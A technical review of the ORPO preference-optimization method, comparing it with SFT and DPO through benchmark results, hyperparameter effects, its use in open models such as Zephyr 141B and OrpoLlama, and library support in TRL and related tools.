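Poorly chosen settings can make a DPO model worse than the SFT model it started from. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. At 4B, the best combination scored 176 Elo points above the SFT model, and the worst scored about 295 points below the best, or about 119 below the SFT model. On chat benchmarks, the best learning rate at this size was $4 \times 10^{-7}$, about a twelfth of the $5 \times 10^{-6}$ used for DPO in the ORPO paper. Mahadik and colleagues also found that good settings do not transfer reliably between models or datasets, so their results don't prove that the ORPO paper's rate was wrong for Phi-2 or Llama-2, but they do show that a single untuned rate is a poor basis for judging DPO.

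The choice of checkpoint is another possible weakness. Hong and colleagues kept the DPO checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss, usually from the first or second epoch. Tunstall and colleagues saw strong overfitting after one epoch of DPO, but their best model on MT-Bench was trained for three epochs. Among the settings Mahadik and colleagues tried, picking the one with the lowest validation loss gave chat results that were, on average, closer to the worst than to the best.

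For OPT, Phi-2 and Llama-2, Hong and colleagues also trained ORPO for up to ten epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss, while they trained the SFT baseline for one epoch. Some of ORPO's lead over SFT could therefore come from longer training rather than the penalty. Hong and colleagues do not include Mistral in the checkpoint rule and describe its training as a single epoch, so the ten-epoch setting probably applied only to the other models.

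ORPO can also be sensitive to the learning rate. On math problems, *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) found that ORPO worked best at a learning rate of $7 \times 10^{-7}$, about eleven times lower than the rate Hong and colleagues used. Their rate may suit general instruction data better, but it is evidently not a safe default for every task.

### What the Zephyr comparison shows

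Zephyr-β is a much stronger baseline, because its developers had tuned the two-stage pipeline to produce a good chat model. But the two models differ in data as well as method. Zephyr-β was trained on about 200,000 SFT dialogues in addition to UltraFeedback, and Mistral-ORPO-β was trained on cleaned preference pairs. Hong and colleagues gave the size of Zephyr's SFT set as 20,000 in their preprint and corrected it to 200,000 in the EMNLP version.

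The choice of data had a large effect on the Mistral-ORPO results. Both models used the same method and configuration, but the cleaned dataset raised the AlpacaEval 1 score from 87.92% to 91.41%, a larger difference than the gap between Mistral-ORPO-α and Zephyr-β. Mistral-ORPO-α is the better model to compare with Zephyr-β because it was not trained on the cleaned pairs. It scored lower than Zephyr-β on AlpacaEval 1 and MT-Bench, about the same on AlpacaEval 2, and higher on IFEval.

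Hong and colleagues cite the smaller dataset as an advantage of ORPO, since their models reached similar scores with 61,000 conversations instead of roughly 270,000. Needing less data is useful in practice, but this advantage may not come from the ORPO loss, because more SFT data do not always help. When Tunstall and colleagues first trained on all of UltraChat, their model made capitalization errors and began answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", so they had to filter the dataset down to 200,000 dialogues. The ORPO paper does not include a Mistral model trained with SFT and DPO on UltraFeedback alone, which would have shown whether Zephyr needed UltraChat at all.

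An ablation by Tunstall and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the loss. They trained Mistral 7B in four ways, to which the last row adds Mistral-ORPO-α:

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback, no SFT | 4.76 | 30.76% |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then on the top UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.54% |
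| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.07% |
| ORPO on UltraFeedback, no SFT | 7.23 | 87.92% |

Each stage in the table ran for one epoch. The first and last rows use the same base model and essentially the same preference data, with no separate SFT stage. DPO alone did not teach the model the chat format, so the model answered questions and then kept printing the markers that separate speakers. Mistral-ORPO-α evidently learned to hold a conversation. This is the best evidence in the original results that ORPO can work without a separate SFT run, and the supervised part of its loss is the natural explanation. The learning rate may also have contributed. If the DPO run used Zephyr's usual rate, ORPO's was sixteen times as high, and a base model learning a new format in one epoch probably needs larger steps.

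ORPO is also slightly ahead of the two-stage model in this table, but Zephyr-β, with three epochs of DPO, reached 7.34 and 90.60%. The results therefore support the claim that ORPO produces a chat model of about Zephyr's quality in a single stage, but they do not show that it is better than SFT followed by well-tuned DPO, a question for later controlled studies.

### Training time

Hong and colleagues timed one epoch of training Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with two A100 GPUs. DPO took 12.6 hours, not counting SFT, and ORPO took 5.5 hours, or 56% less. Based on the number of forward and backward passes, ORPO should save only 20% to 25%. The rest may come from the batch size. Each GPU could fit four examples at a time with ORPO but only one with DPO, and GPUs are inefficient at very small batches. Computing the reference model's log-probabilities in advance would probably have removed much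 of this difference.

Ten epochs of ORPO would cancel the saving, but the Mistral models needed only one.

### Diversity of the answers

Hong and colleagues also measured how much the models' answers varied. They took 160 prompts from AlpacaEval and sampled five answers to each at a temperature of 1.0, so that the model drew tokens according to its unmodified probabilities. Gemini-Pro then turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The measure is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings $h_i$ of $N$ answers:

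$$D = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(h_i, h_j)$$

A higher value means less diversity. The published formula has a factor of 1/2 where an ordinary average would have 2, so its result cannot exceed 0.25. The reported values go up to 0.90, so they must be ordinary averages.

| Model | Answers to the same prompt | Answers to different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 0.8012 | 0.6019 |
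| Phi-2, ORPO | 0.8909 | 0.5173 |
| Llama-2, SFT then DPO | 0.8889 | 0.5658 |
| Llama-2, ORPO | 0.9008 | 0.5091 |

With ORPO, answers to the same prompt were more alike, and answers to different prompts were less alike. Hong and colleagues conclude that ORPO concentrates probability on the desired tokens and makes answers more specific to the instruction. This would be useful for a chat assistant but less useful for brainstorming, where a user wants several different answers.

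The DPO models in this table are the same weak baselines, including the Llama-2 model whose outputs could not be evaluated on AlpacaEval. A model that responds to many prompts with similar broken or generic text will have high similarity across prompts, whatever method was used to train it. The measurements may therefore reflect whether a model works more than whether it was trained with ORPO or DPO. Zephyr-β would have been a more informative comparison.

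### Limits that the authors concede

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they compared ORPO with only a few other preference methods and trained no model larger than 7B parameters. Their experiments covered only two general-purpose preference datasets, so they planned to test ORPO on data from more domains and of varying quality. They also left open how ORPO changes the pretrained model internally and what happens if another round of preference training follows it.

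## Use in open models and training software

ORPO spread quickly in the spring of 2024. On 5 April, a few weeks after the preprint, the data company Argilla and its partner MantisNLP published an explainer on it in their series *RLHF and alternatives* (2024). The TRL library added an ORPO trainer in version 0.8.2, announced in Hugging Face's *ORPO Trainer & Vision LLMs support for SFTTrainer, KTO fixes*. According to Hugging Face, Kashif Rasul, Lewis Tunstall and Alvaro Bartolome contributed the trainer. The three then worked with Hong and Lee to try ORPO on a model about twenty times the size of the largest in the original paper.

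### Zephyr 141B

Hugging Face, Argilla and KAIST jointly trained Zephyr 141B-A35B with ORPO. According to Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 141B-A35B*, the purpose was to test how well ORPO works at scale. They started from Mixtral 8x22B, a mixture-of-experts base model from Mistral AI that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The card lists 35 billion active parameters out of 141 billion, while *zephyr-orpo-141b-A35b-v0.1*, from the model catalog PromptLayer, lists 39 billion active parameters.

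The training data were about 7,000 preference pairs from Argilla's distilabel-capybara-dpo-7k-binarized dataset. These are synthetic multi-turn conversations with answers scored by language models. The dataset is about a ninth the size of UltraFeedback.

Training ran for three epochs, or roughly 660 updates at 32 pairs per batch. It took 1.3 hours on four nodes of eight H100 GPUs, or about 42 GPU-hours. The peak learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-6}$, and the card does not list $\lambda$.

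The training time was short mostly because the dataset was small. Hugging Face presents ORPO as much more efficient than DPO because it needs no SFT step. By the earlier count of forward and backward passes, one epoch of SFT followed by three of DPO would have needed 1.5 times as much compute, or about two hours on the same data and hardware.

Memory may have mattered more at this size. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model would fill 2.26 of the 2.56 terabytes on 32 GPUs of 80 GB each, and a reference model would take another 0.28 terabytes, nearly all that remained. DPO would then have needed more GPUs, a more compact optimizer, or reference log-probabilities computed in advance.

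The model card compares Zephyr 141B with two instruction-tuned mixture-of-experts models, Databricks's DBRX Instruct and Mistral AI's smaller Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and AGIEval consists of questions from exams written for people.

| Model | MT-Bench | IFEval | BBH | AGIEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 141B, ORPO | 8.17 | 65.06 | 58.96 | 44.16 |
| DBRX Instruct | 8.26 | 52.13 | 48.50 | 41.16 |
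| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 8.30 | 55.08 | 45.31 | 47.68 |

Hugging Face ran all three models with the same evaluation software, using each model's own chat format, so these scores are more comparable than the IFEval scores in the ORPO paper. Zephyr 141B scores clearly higher than the other two on IFEval and BBH. It scores lowest on MT-Bench, which is cited in the card as an example of its strong performance, though the gaps are too small to mean much. It also scores lower than the much smaller Mixtral on AGIEval.

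These scores do not isolate the effect of ORPO, because each model in the table has a different base model. Zephyr 141B's lead on BBH could reflect the strength of its base model, Mixtral 8x22B. The model card has no scores for that base model or for a version trained with SFT and DPO. The project does show that ORPO can turn a very large base model into a working chat model with only 7,000 pairs. However, Hugging Face warns that Zephyr 141B had no safety training and can produce problematic outputs.

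### Llama 3 8B and a mix of 40,000 pairs

The best-known individual project is OrpoLlama-3-8B by Maxime Labonne, who also wrote a tutorial on how to train it. Featherless' *OrpoLlama-3-8B* (2024), a page from a company that hosts models, dates the model to 18 April 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3. Labonne trained the 8B base model for one epoch on orpo-dpo-mix-40k, his collection of about 40,000 preference pairs that can be used for either ORPO or DPO.

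Labonne's model card, *OrpoLlama-3-8B*, leaves most training settings to the tutorial but gives results for four models, including a trial run on only 1,000 pairs:

| Model | Average | AGIEval | GPT4All | TruthfulQA | Bigbench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 45.42 | 31.10 | 69.95 | 43.91 | 36.70 |
| ORPO, 1,000 pairs | 46.76 | 31.56 | 70.19 | 48.11 | 37.17 |
| ORPO, full mix | 48.63 | 34.17 | 70.59 | 52.39 | 37.36 |
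| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 51.34 | 41.22 | 69.86 | 51.65 | 42.64 |

Labonne points out that the ORPO model beats Meta's Instruct version on GPT4All and TruthfulQA. It leads by about 0.7 points on each but trails by 7 points on AGIEval and 5 on Bigbench. The comparison with the base model is more informative because both ORPO runs started from it. Training on the full mix raised the average by 3.2 points, and about two-thirds of that gain came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The trial run achieved about 40% of the 3.2-point gain with a fortieth of the data.

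These tests are mostly multiple-choice, so they measure how much knowledge and reasoning ability the model kept through training. They are less suited to measuring how well it holds a conversation, which was the main thing it had to learn.

Other users trained on the same mix. The card for one such model, *ft-Llama3-8b-orpo*, includes the final evaluation log, which is a good example of how misleading ORPO's metrics can be. Its author used a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-6}$, the same as Hong and colleagues. The card gives these values for the evaluation set:

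| Metric | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean log-probability, chosen | −0.9993 |
| Mean log-probability, rejected | −1.7478 |
| `rewards/chosen` | −0.0999 |
| `rewards/margins` | 0.0749 |
| `rewards/accuracies` | 0.4000 |
| `log_odds_chosen` | 0.7314 |
| `log_odds_ratio` | −0.7026 |
| `nll_loss` | 0.8281 |

The reward is $\lambda$ times the mean log-probability, so $\lambda$ must have been 0.1. The average margin is positive because the chosen answers are on average much more probable per token than the rejected ones. Yet the chosen answer scored higher in only 40% of pairs, and the odds-ratio term is 0.703, slightly worse than the 0.693 of a model that assigns both answers equal probability. A few pairs with very improbable rejected answers can raise the average margin even when the rejected answer scores higher in most pairs.

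Hugging Face's guide to the trainer recommends watching the reward margin and treats a rise as a sign that the model is improving. Watching the accuracy as well is safer. The exact figure of 0.4000 suggests that this evaluation set was very small, so the log is weak evidence of how well the run went.

It is also unclear from the log whether the supervised loss covers the prompt. The logged `nll_loss` is 0.828, but it would be 0.999 if it were averaged over the same answer tokens as the log-probabilities, and in the same way. The difference could come from including prompt tokens in the supervised loss or from an average that gives long answers more weight.

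### The Chinese-Chat models

Shenzhi Wang and colleagues used ORPO for the narrower purpose of correcting Llama 3 Instruct's language use, since it often answered Chinese questions in English or mixed the two languages, according to SourcePulse's project summary, *Llama3-Chinese-Chat*. PromptLayer's *Llama3-8B-Chinese-Chat* lists Llama 3 8B Instruct, rather than a base model, as the starting point, with about 100,000 preference pairs and a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$. For the larger version, PromptLayer's *Llama3-70B-Chinese-Chat* lists Llama 3 70B Instruct, more than 100,000 pairs and half that learning rate.

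A later version uses Llama 3.1 8B. The settings in a copy of its model card on Hugging Face are:

- $\lambda$ of 0.05
- a peak learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$
- three epochs with 128 pairs per batch
- training of all parameters, with up to 8,192 tokens of context

A $\lambda$ of 0.05 makes the penalty very small. For the pair in the earlier worked example, the upward weight on the chosen answer would be 1.04, about 30 times the downward weight of 0.035 on the rejected one. Training at this setting is close to plain SFT on the chosen answers. If those answers are in good Chinese, SFT alone might well have fixed the language problem. A run with $\lambda = 0$ would have been a simple test of this.

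The 70B model reportedly matches GPT-4 on C-Eval and CMMLU, two collections of exam questions in Chinese. These exams mainly test knowledge, most of which Llama 3 70B Instruct already had, so the relevant comparison is with the unmodified Instruct model, not with GPT-4.

A recipe in ModelScope's guide also starts from Llama 3 8B Instruct and uses a Chinese and English preference dataset, but it sets $\lambda$ to 0.5, ten times the value on the Chinese-Chat card. It trains LoRA adapters at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for two epochs. Because the two recipes differ in several ways, comparing their results could not show which $\lambda$ is better.

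Even the example in Hugging Face's guide to the ORPO trainer starts from an instruct model. The guide describes Qwen 0.5B as "the base model", but the code loads Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. Training took about 30 minutes on eight GPUs. In all these cases, ORPO follows someone else's instruction tuning, and its supervised loss can overwrite part of what the model learned from that tuning. These projects therefore don't test whether one stage can replace two.

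### Why ORPO suited hobbyists

ORPO saved a good deal of work for people with one or two GPUs and a new base model, because they had only one training run to set up. They could also use the many preference datasets already published for DPO, since ORPO takes the same format.

ORPO training can run on modest hardware, mostly because of LoRA and compressed weights. ModelScope's LoRA recipe fits on two GPUs with 24 GB each, as in high-end gaming cards, or takes about 40 GB on one. A tutorial on Stephen Diehl's website, *Fine-tuning with ORPO and Unsloth*, loads Llama 3 8B with 4 bits per weight, so the weights take up only about 4 GB. It then trains LoRA adapters on UltraFeedback for three epochs, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-6}$.

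The tutorial uses the values Hong and colleagues used for Mistral, but LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than training all parameters does. ModelScope's rate is about six times the tutorial's. A hobbyist who followed the tutorial might get a model that had barely changed and wrongly blame ORPO.

Another selling point was that ORPO needs only one model in memory, though this saves little with LoRA. Yet according to the documentation of Ludwig, another training library, ORPO saves roughly half of DPO's GPU memory, far more than the 11% estimated earlier for training all parameters of a 7B model.

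### Library support in 2026

TRL still includes ORPO in 2026 but classifies it as experimental. According to Hugging Face's *Releases*, version 0.26.0 moved the trainers for ORPO, PPO and several other methods into a separate, experimental part of the library and added a warning for people who still used the old location. Code that once imported the ORPO trainer from `trl` now has to import it from `trl.experimental.orpo`.

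The label "experimental" refers to the software's stability. According to Hugging Face's *Experimental*, anything in this part of TRL may change or disappear in any release without notice, and using it in production is not advised. ORPO is not deprecated, which would mean its removal was already planned. But a user who wants to repeat an ORPO run a year later should record the exact version of TRL.

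Hugging Face's blog post *TRL v1.0* (31 March 2026) uses ORPO as its example of an experimental trainer and SFT as its example of a stable one. A method becomes stable when enough people use it to justify the work of maintaining it. DPO is also stable. The post names KTO, which learns from single answers labeled good or bad, as a candidate for promotion to stable, but does not name ORPO. A later version of the front page of Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation lists KTO as stable and ORPO as still experimental.

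This suggests that ORPO has fewer users than DPO relative to the work of maintaining it, not that it produces worse models. TRL's PPO trainer is also experimental, despite PPO's long history in RLHF, as is the trainer it uses for SimPO.

Most of the other popular tools depend on TRL for ORPO:

| Library | ORPO support | Name for $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | Own trainer, experimental | `beta` |
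| Axolotl | Wraps TRL's trainer | `orpo_alpha` |
| LLaMA-Factory | Through TRL | "orpo beta" on the Chinese-Chat card |
| Unsloth | Speeds up the model and uses TRL's trainer | `beta` |

Axolotl's *RLHF (Beta)* lists ORPO as a supported method in 2026. The beta label applies to all of Axolotl's preference and reinforcement learning methods. An older version of the documentation gives the setting `orpo_alpha: 0.1`. Unsloth covers ORPO on the same page as DPO and KTO.

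Axolotl and Unsloth build on TRL, so a breaking change in TRL reaches their users immediately, as Hugging Face acknowledges. The TRL 1.0 post also compares nine training libraries, of which only TRL and LLaMA-Factory offer ORPO. OpenRLHF and torchtune support DPO but no other preference method. If TRL dropped its ORPO trainer, most of the convenient ORPO implementations would disappear at once, though independent ones such as EasyDeL's would remain.

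The settings suggested for ORPO in TRL may need to be changed to reproduce Mistral-ORPO-β. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* recommends a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and five epochs, and attributes both to the paper's appendix. Hong and colleagues, however, give a maximum rate of $8 \times 10^{-6}$ and say they trained Mistral for one epoch.

ORPO is less prominent in 2026 in large part because developers' training goals have changed. According to Hugging Face, attention moved from PPO to DPO and its relatives, then to reinforcement learning on tasks such as math and code, where a program can check the answer. The leading method for these tasks is GRPO, which has the model write several answers to each prompt and rewards the better ones. ORPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so it can learn from the model's own attempts only if someone first turns them into preference pairs.

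TRL's *Paper Index* also includes Triple Preference Optimization, a newer method that, like ORPO, needs neither a separate SFT stage nor a reference model. For each prompt, it uses a preference pair and a third, "gold" answer for the supervised loss. ORPO uses the chosen answer for both the supervised loss and the preference comparison, even when that answer is only the better of two mediocre ones. The newer method, however, requires someone to supply the gold answers.

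The main introduction to ORPO for beginners is still Labonne's 2024 Llama 3 tutorial. Hugging Face's *Community Tutorials* page recommends it in the documentation for TRL 1.12.0, now listing the trainer under its experimental name.

### Popularity and the missing DPO runs

Popularity is a poor guide to ORPO's quality. *Llama3-8B-Chinese-Chat*, which was trained with ORPO, has 677 likes on Hugging Face, but people may have liked it because it was an early Chinese version of Llama 3, regardless of the loss used to train it. TRL had 3 million downloads a month in March 2026, but that figure covers more than 75 training methods, of which ORPO is one.

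The scores on the model cards don't isolate the effect of ORPO, because they also depend on the base model, the preference pairs and the training settings. OrpoLlama and Llama 3 Instruct differ in nearly all of these factors and in the loss, as do Zephyr 141B and DBRX. Developers also choose which runs to publish and which tests to report, so unsuccessful ORPO runs rarely appear.

A matched run would start from the same base model, train with SFT on the chosen answers, and then apply DPO to the same pairs. Each method would need its own tuned learning rate. Most of these projects could have done this. The datasets already work with DPO, and even for Zephyr 141B a run would have taken about two hours on the same GPUs, plus tuning time.

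An SFT run without DPO would have taken even less compute and been just as useful as a comparison. Labonne's gain on TruthfulQA, for example, might come largely from the supervised loss, in which case the 40,000 rejected answers contributed little.

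## One stage against two under controlled conditions

A fair test of ORPO's main claim needs the same base model, the same preference pairs and a tuned run of each method. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran such a test with the Llama 3.1 8B base model and the 61,135 pairs of UltraFeedback. They ran SFT for the two-stage models on the chosen answers from those pairs, so neither approach had extra data.

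### The main comparison

The hyperparameter search for one-stage ORPO covered three learning rates ($6 \times 10^{-6}$, $8 \times 10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$), four values of $\lambda$ (0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0) and one or two epochs, for a total of 24 combinations. The two-stage runs began with one epoch of SFT at a learning rate of $6 \times 10^{-6}$, followed by one epoch of preference training at $5 \times 10^{-7}$, $7 \times 10^{-7}$ or $10^{-6}$. The second stage used either the full ORPO loss or the odds-ratio term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}$ alone.

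The table gives the best result for each plan in percent, with standard errors for AlpacaEval 2 in brackets.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7 (0.43) | 4.5 (0.63) | 3.5 |
| One-stage ORPO | 14.8 (0.71) | 10.3 (0.95) | 8.4 |
| SFT, then the full ORPO loss | 13.4 (0.69) | 9.3 (0.91) | 7.7 |
| SFT, then the odds-ratio term alone | 24.1 (0.84) | 17.8 (1.17) | 15.3 |
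| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 (0.85) | 20.0 (1.18) | 17.5 |

One-stage ORPO scored more than twice as high as SFT alone, so the model probably learned something from the rejected answers. But it scored 8.6 points lower than SFT followed by DPO on the length-controlled win rate, a gap of almost eight standard errors, and its Arena-Hard score was less than half of DPO's.

Training with the odds-ratio term after SFT performs about as well as DPO. It scores slightly higher on the length-controlled win rate and slightly lower on the other two measures, with every difference within the margin of error. However, this variant is no longer a one-stage method, because it needs a finished SFT run and omits the supervised loss that lets ORPO start from a base model. It keeps ORPO's odds ratio and still needs no reference model.

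The search may have been too narrow for one-stage ORPO. Its best run used the highest $\lambda$ and the highest learning rate tested, and the advantage of $\lambda = 1.0$ was clearest after two epochs, the longest training tried. Higher values or longer training might therefore have done better, though they seem unlikely to close a gap of almost nine points. The result also casts doubt on the usual default of $\lambda = 0.1$, at least for models evaluated on AlpacaEval.

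The two-stage runs outperformed one-stage ORPO with less compute. In the units of the earlier compute table, one epoch of SFT and one of the odds-ratio term takes 9 per pair, SFT followed by DPO takes 11, and two epochs of one-stage ORPO takes 12.

### Which change made the difference?

The best ORPO variant differs from one-stage ORPO by adding a separate SFT stage and removing the supervised loss from preference training. The run with the full loss after SFT separates the effects of these two changes. Adding the SFT stage alone did not improve the length-controlled score, which went from 14.8 to 13.4. Removing the supervised loss as well raised it to 24.1.

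Almost all of the gain therefore came with the second change. The SFT stage still matters because it makes the supervised loss unnecessary. In a later experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues applied the odds-ratio term directly to the base model and found it much less effective than when applied after even a small amount of SFT.

Learning rates are an obvious alternative explanation. The best one-stage run used $10^{-5}$, while the best run with the odds-ratio term alone used $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a twentieth of that. SFT and preference training generally need very different rates. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for SFT and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for DPO as the most common choices, a fortyfold difference. A one-stage method has to use a single rate for both tasks, and a rate high enough to teach a base model the chat format may be too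 high for learning preferences.

This could explain part of the gap between one-stage and two-stage training, but it cannot explain the gap between the two ORPO runs that followed SFT. Both started from an SFT model and used the best of the same three low learning rates. The best rate for the full loss was $10^{-6}$, only twice the best rate for the odds-ratio term alone, yet the full loss scored 10.7 points lower.

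The SFT learning rate can also affect the final model. Wang and colleagues lowered this rate and then ran DPO as usual, which raised the win rate from 15.6% to 21.5% in their best case. They argue that the usual SFT loss has no effective term to keep the model close to the base model, and that smaller steps partly make up for this. One-stage training does not allow this adjustment, since a lower learning rate would also slow preference learning.

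### Does the odds-ratio term make the supervised loss redundant?

The earlier algebraic argument, that $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}$ already contains the supervised loss, came from a comparison with a closely related one-stage method, aligned supervised fine-tuning, which *ASFT* (2024) introduced. ASFT also adds a preference term to the supervised loss and also uses log odds, but it scores each answer separately:

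$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\big[-\log \sigma(\log \text{odds}_w) - \log \sigma(-\log \text{odds}_l)\big]$$

The sigmoid of the log odds is $P$, so the bracketed part equals $-\log P_w - \log(1 - P_l)$. The first term is the supervised loss again, and the second is an unlikelihood penalty on the whole rejected answer. ORPO's preference loss has the same two terms plus a third, $\log\big(P_w(1 - P_l) + P_l(1 - P_w)\big)$.

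The argument is good for ASFT because its preference term pushes up the chosen answer's probability with a weight of 1, regardless of how probable the rejected answer is.

In ORPO, the third term opposes the first and cancels it completely as $P_l$ goes to 0. The next table shows this for a chosen answer with a mean log-probability of −1.5.

| Rejected answer, mean log-probability | $-\log P_w$ | $-\log(1 - P_l)$ | Third term | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}$ | Upward weight on chosen |
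|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1.500 | 0.252 | −1.059 | 0.693 | 0.64 |
| −3.0 | 1.500 | 0.051 | −1.384 | 0.168 | 0.20 |
| −6.0 | 1.500 | 0.002 | −1.494 | 0.009 | 0.01 |

In the last row, the model still assigns the chosen answer a fairly low probability, about 0.22 per token, but $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}$ has practically stopped raising it. So we can't conclude from the algebra alone that the supervised loss is redundant.

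The experiment shows that the supervised loss is unnecessary after SFT, but a simpler explanation is that SFT has already provided the training this loss would add. ASFT's results are consistent with this explanation. Removing the explicit supervised loss after SFT raised ASFT's length-controlled score from 11.4 to 16.4, about half of ORPO's improvement. ASFT's preference term still contains a supervised loss at full strength, so the change removed only part of the supervised training.

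### A supervised loss that keeps pulling

The supervised loss could hold back preference training because it keeps training the model to imitate the chosen answer even when the model already prefers that answer by a wide margin. Suppose the chosen answer has an average token log-probability of −0.7, the rejected one has −3.0, and $\lambda = 1$. The odds-ratio term then pushes the chosen answer up with a weight of only 0.10, while the supervised loss adds 1.00, so more than 90% of the upward push comes from imitation.

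The supervised loss raises the probability of the chosen answer and, because of the gradient entanglement described earlier, tends to raise that of the rejected answer too. Without this loss, training can lower the probability of the rejected answer in many more pairs.

A similar conflict occurs in DPO when an NLL term is added to stop the chosen answers from losing probability. According to *Rethinking DPO* (2025), a weight large enough to correct the problem fully also lets the NLL term dominate the updates, which increases the risk of overfitting.

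Other results show that a supervised loss does not always weaken preference training. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes a Qwen3.5-4B model trained with SFT and then with length-normalized DPO plus a supervised term on the chosen answers. Relative to the reference model, the per-token probability of the rejected answers fell by a factor of about 1.2 million, while that of the chosen answers stayed near its starting point. The supervised term evidently did not stop the model from separating chosen from rejected answers. That run used LoRA and a different preference loss, so it does not directly contradict the ORPO result.

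The supervised loss may even be an advantage on some tasks. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct on grade-school math problems from GSM8K with 20 preference losses, using five random seeds and each method's published default settings. ORPO came first with 53.9% correct, against 49.8% for DPO, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a separate set of runs, SFT on the reference solutions reached 54.4%, so ORPO's lead over DPO may have come mostly from its supervised loss. Imitating a correct solution is useful in math, whereas the chosen answer in a chat dataset is often just the better of two. Li started from an instruct model, so the experiment did not test one-stage training either.

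The continuing pull is the most likely explanation for the drop from 24.1 to 13.4, but Gorbatovski and colleagues did not isolate its effect. Raising $\lambda$ step by step in the second stage would test this directly. If the explanation is right, the full loss should produce scores closer to those of the odds-ratio term alone as the supervised part becomes relatively small.

### Adding beta, and tests on other models

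After these results, Gorbatovski and colleagues kept the separate SFT stage for all further experiments and left out the supervised loss. They also added a factor $\beta$ inside ORPO's sigmoid, which makes the preference term $-\log \sigma(\beta \log \text{OR})$. On Llama 3.1 8B, now trained with SFT on UltraChat before preference training on UltraFeedback, tuning $\beta$ raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate by 3.46 points. On Reddit post summarization with Llama 3.2 3B, it raised the win rate by 7.0 points. ASFT gained more, with increases of 8.27 points in the UltraFeedback experiment and 43.4 points in summarization.

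The next table compares the tuned odds-ratio term with tuned DPO. The instruction rows give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The summary row gives the model's win rate against reference summaries, with GPT-4o as judge. The math rows give average accuracy on six benchmarks, which need no judge model.

| Model and task | SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then odds-ratio term with $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
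| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 35.6 | 91.2 | 90.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instructions | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 10.3 | 26.8 | 28.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, math | 22.2 | 30.2 | 29.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, math | 24.0 | 32.8 | 32.8 |

The two methods are never more than 1.5 points apart. This is good evidence that the odds ratio works as well as DPO's comparison with a reference model when SFT comes first, but none of these rows tests one-stage ORPO.

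The best $\beta$ for math was 0.001 for the 7B model and 0.005 for the 14B model, far below the values given earlier for summaries and instructions. At $\beta = 0.005$, an odds ratio of 18.8 reduces the push by less than 1% relative to equal odds. The math models thus did best with a loss that keeps pushing the two responses in every pair apart about equally hard. Such a small $\beta$ also makes the gradient tiny, but the Adam optimizer largely compensates by rescaling the updates.

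The odds-ratio term seems to need more careful tuning than DPO. On the 8B model, its best configuration beat DPO's, but its top three averaged 25.7, against 26.2 for DPO. The standard deviation among the top three was 2.3 points for ORPO and 0.7 for DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues found more generally that methods with a reference model were less likely to degrade at poorly chosen settings, though their best scores were no higher.

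The reference model also has a drawback. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) study pairs where the reference model gives the rejected answer the higher probability. DPO's training signal weakens once the trained model is less wrong about such a pair than the reference, even if it still ranks the rejected answer higher. Even with a strong reference model, this mismatch affected about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs. ORPO avoids the problem because it has no reference model. The two weaknesses may roughly balance out, which would fit the similar scores in the table.

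### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues found a larger difference between methods with pairwise losses and methods with pointwise losses. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' scores. DPO, SimPO and the odds-ratio term are pairwise, as is IPO, which replaces DPO's log-sigmoid with a squared error. A pointwise loss has one term that rewards a high score for the chosen answer and another that rewards a low score for the rejected one. ASFT is pointwise, as are APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO, which use DPO's log-ratios.

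The best length-controlled win rates on Llama 3.1 8B show a clear separation:

| Pairwise method | Win rate | Pointwise method | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO's odds-ratio term | 28.3 | NCA | 23.2 |
| IPO | 28.2 | Cal-DPO | 23.2 |
| SimPO | 27.7 | APO-Zero | 23.2 |
| DPO | 26.8 | ASFT | 20.8 |

Every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, so this would happen by chance one time in 70. The two groups also separated completely on Arena-Hard, and on both benchmarks with Mistral 7B. The type of score mattered much less. For example, ORPO and ASFT both use log odds but are at opposite ends of the table.

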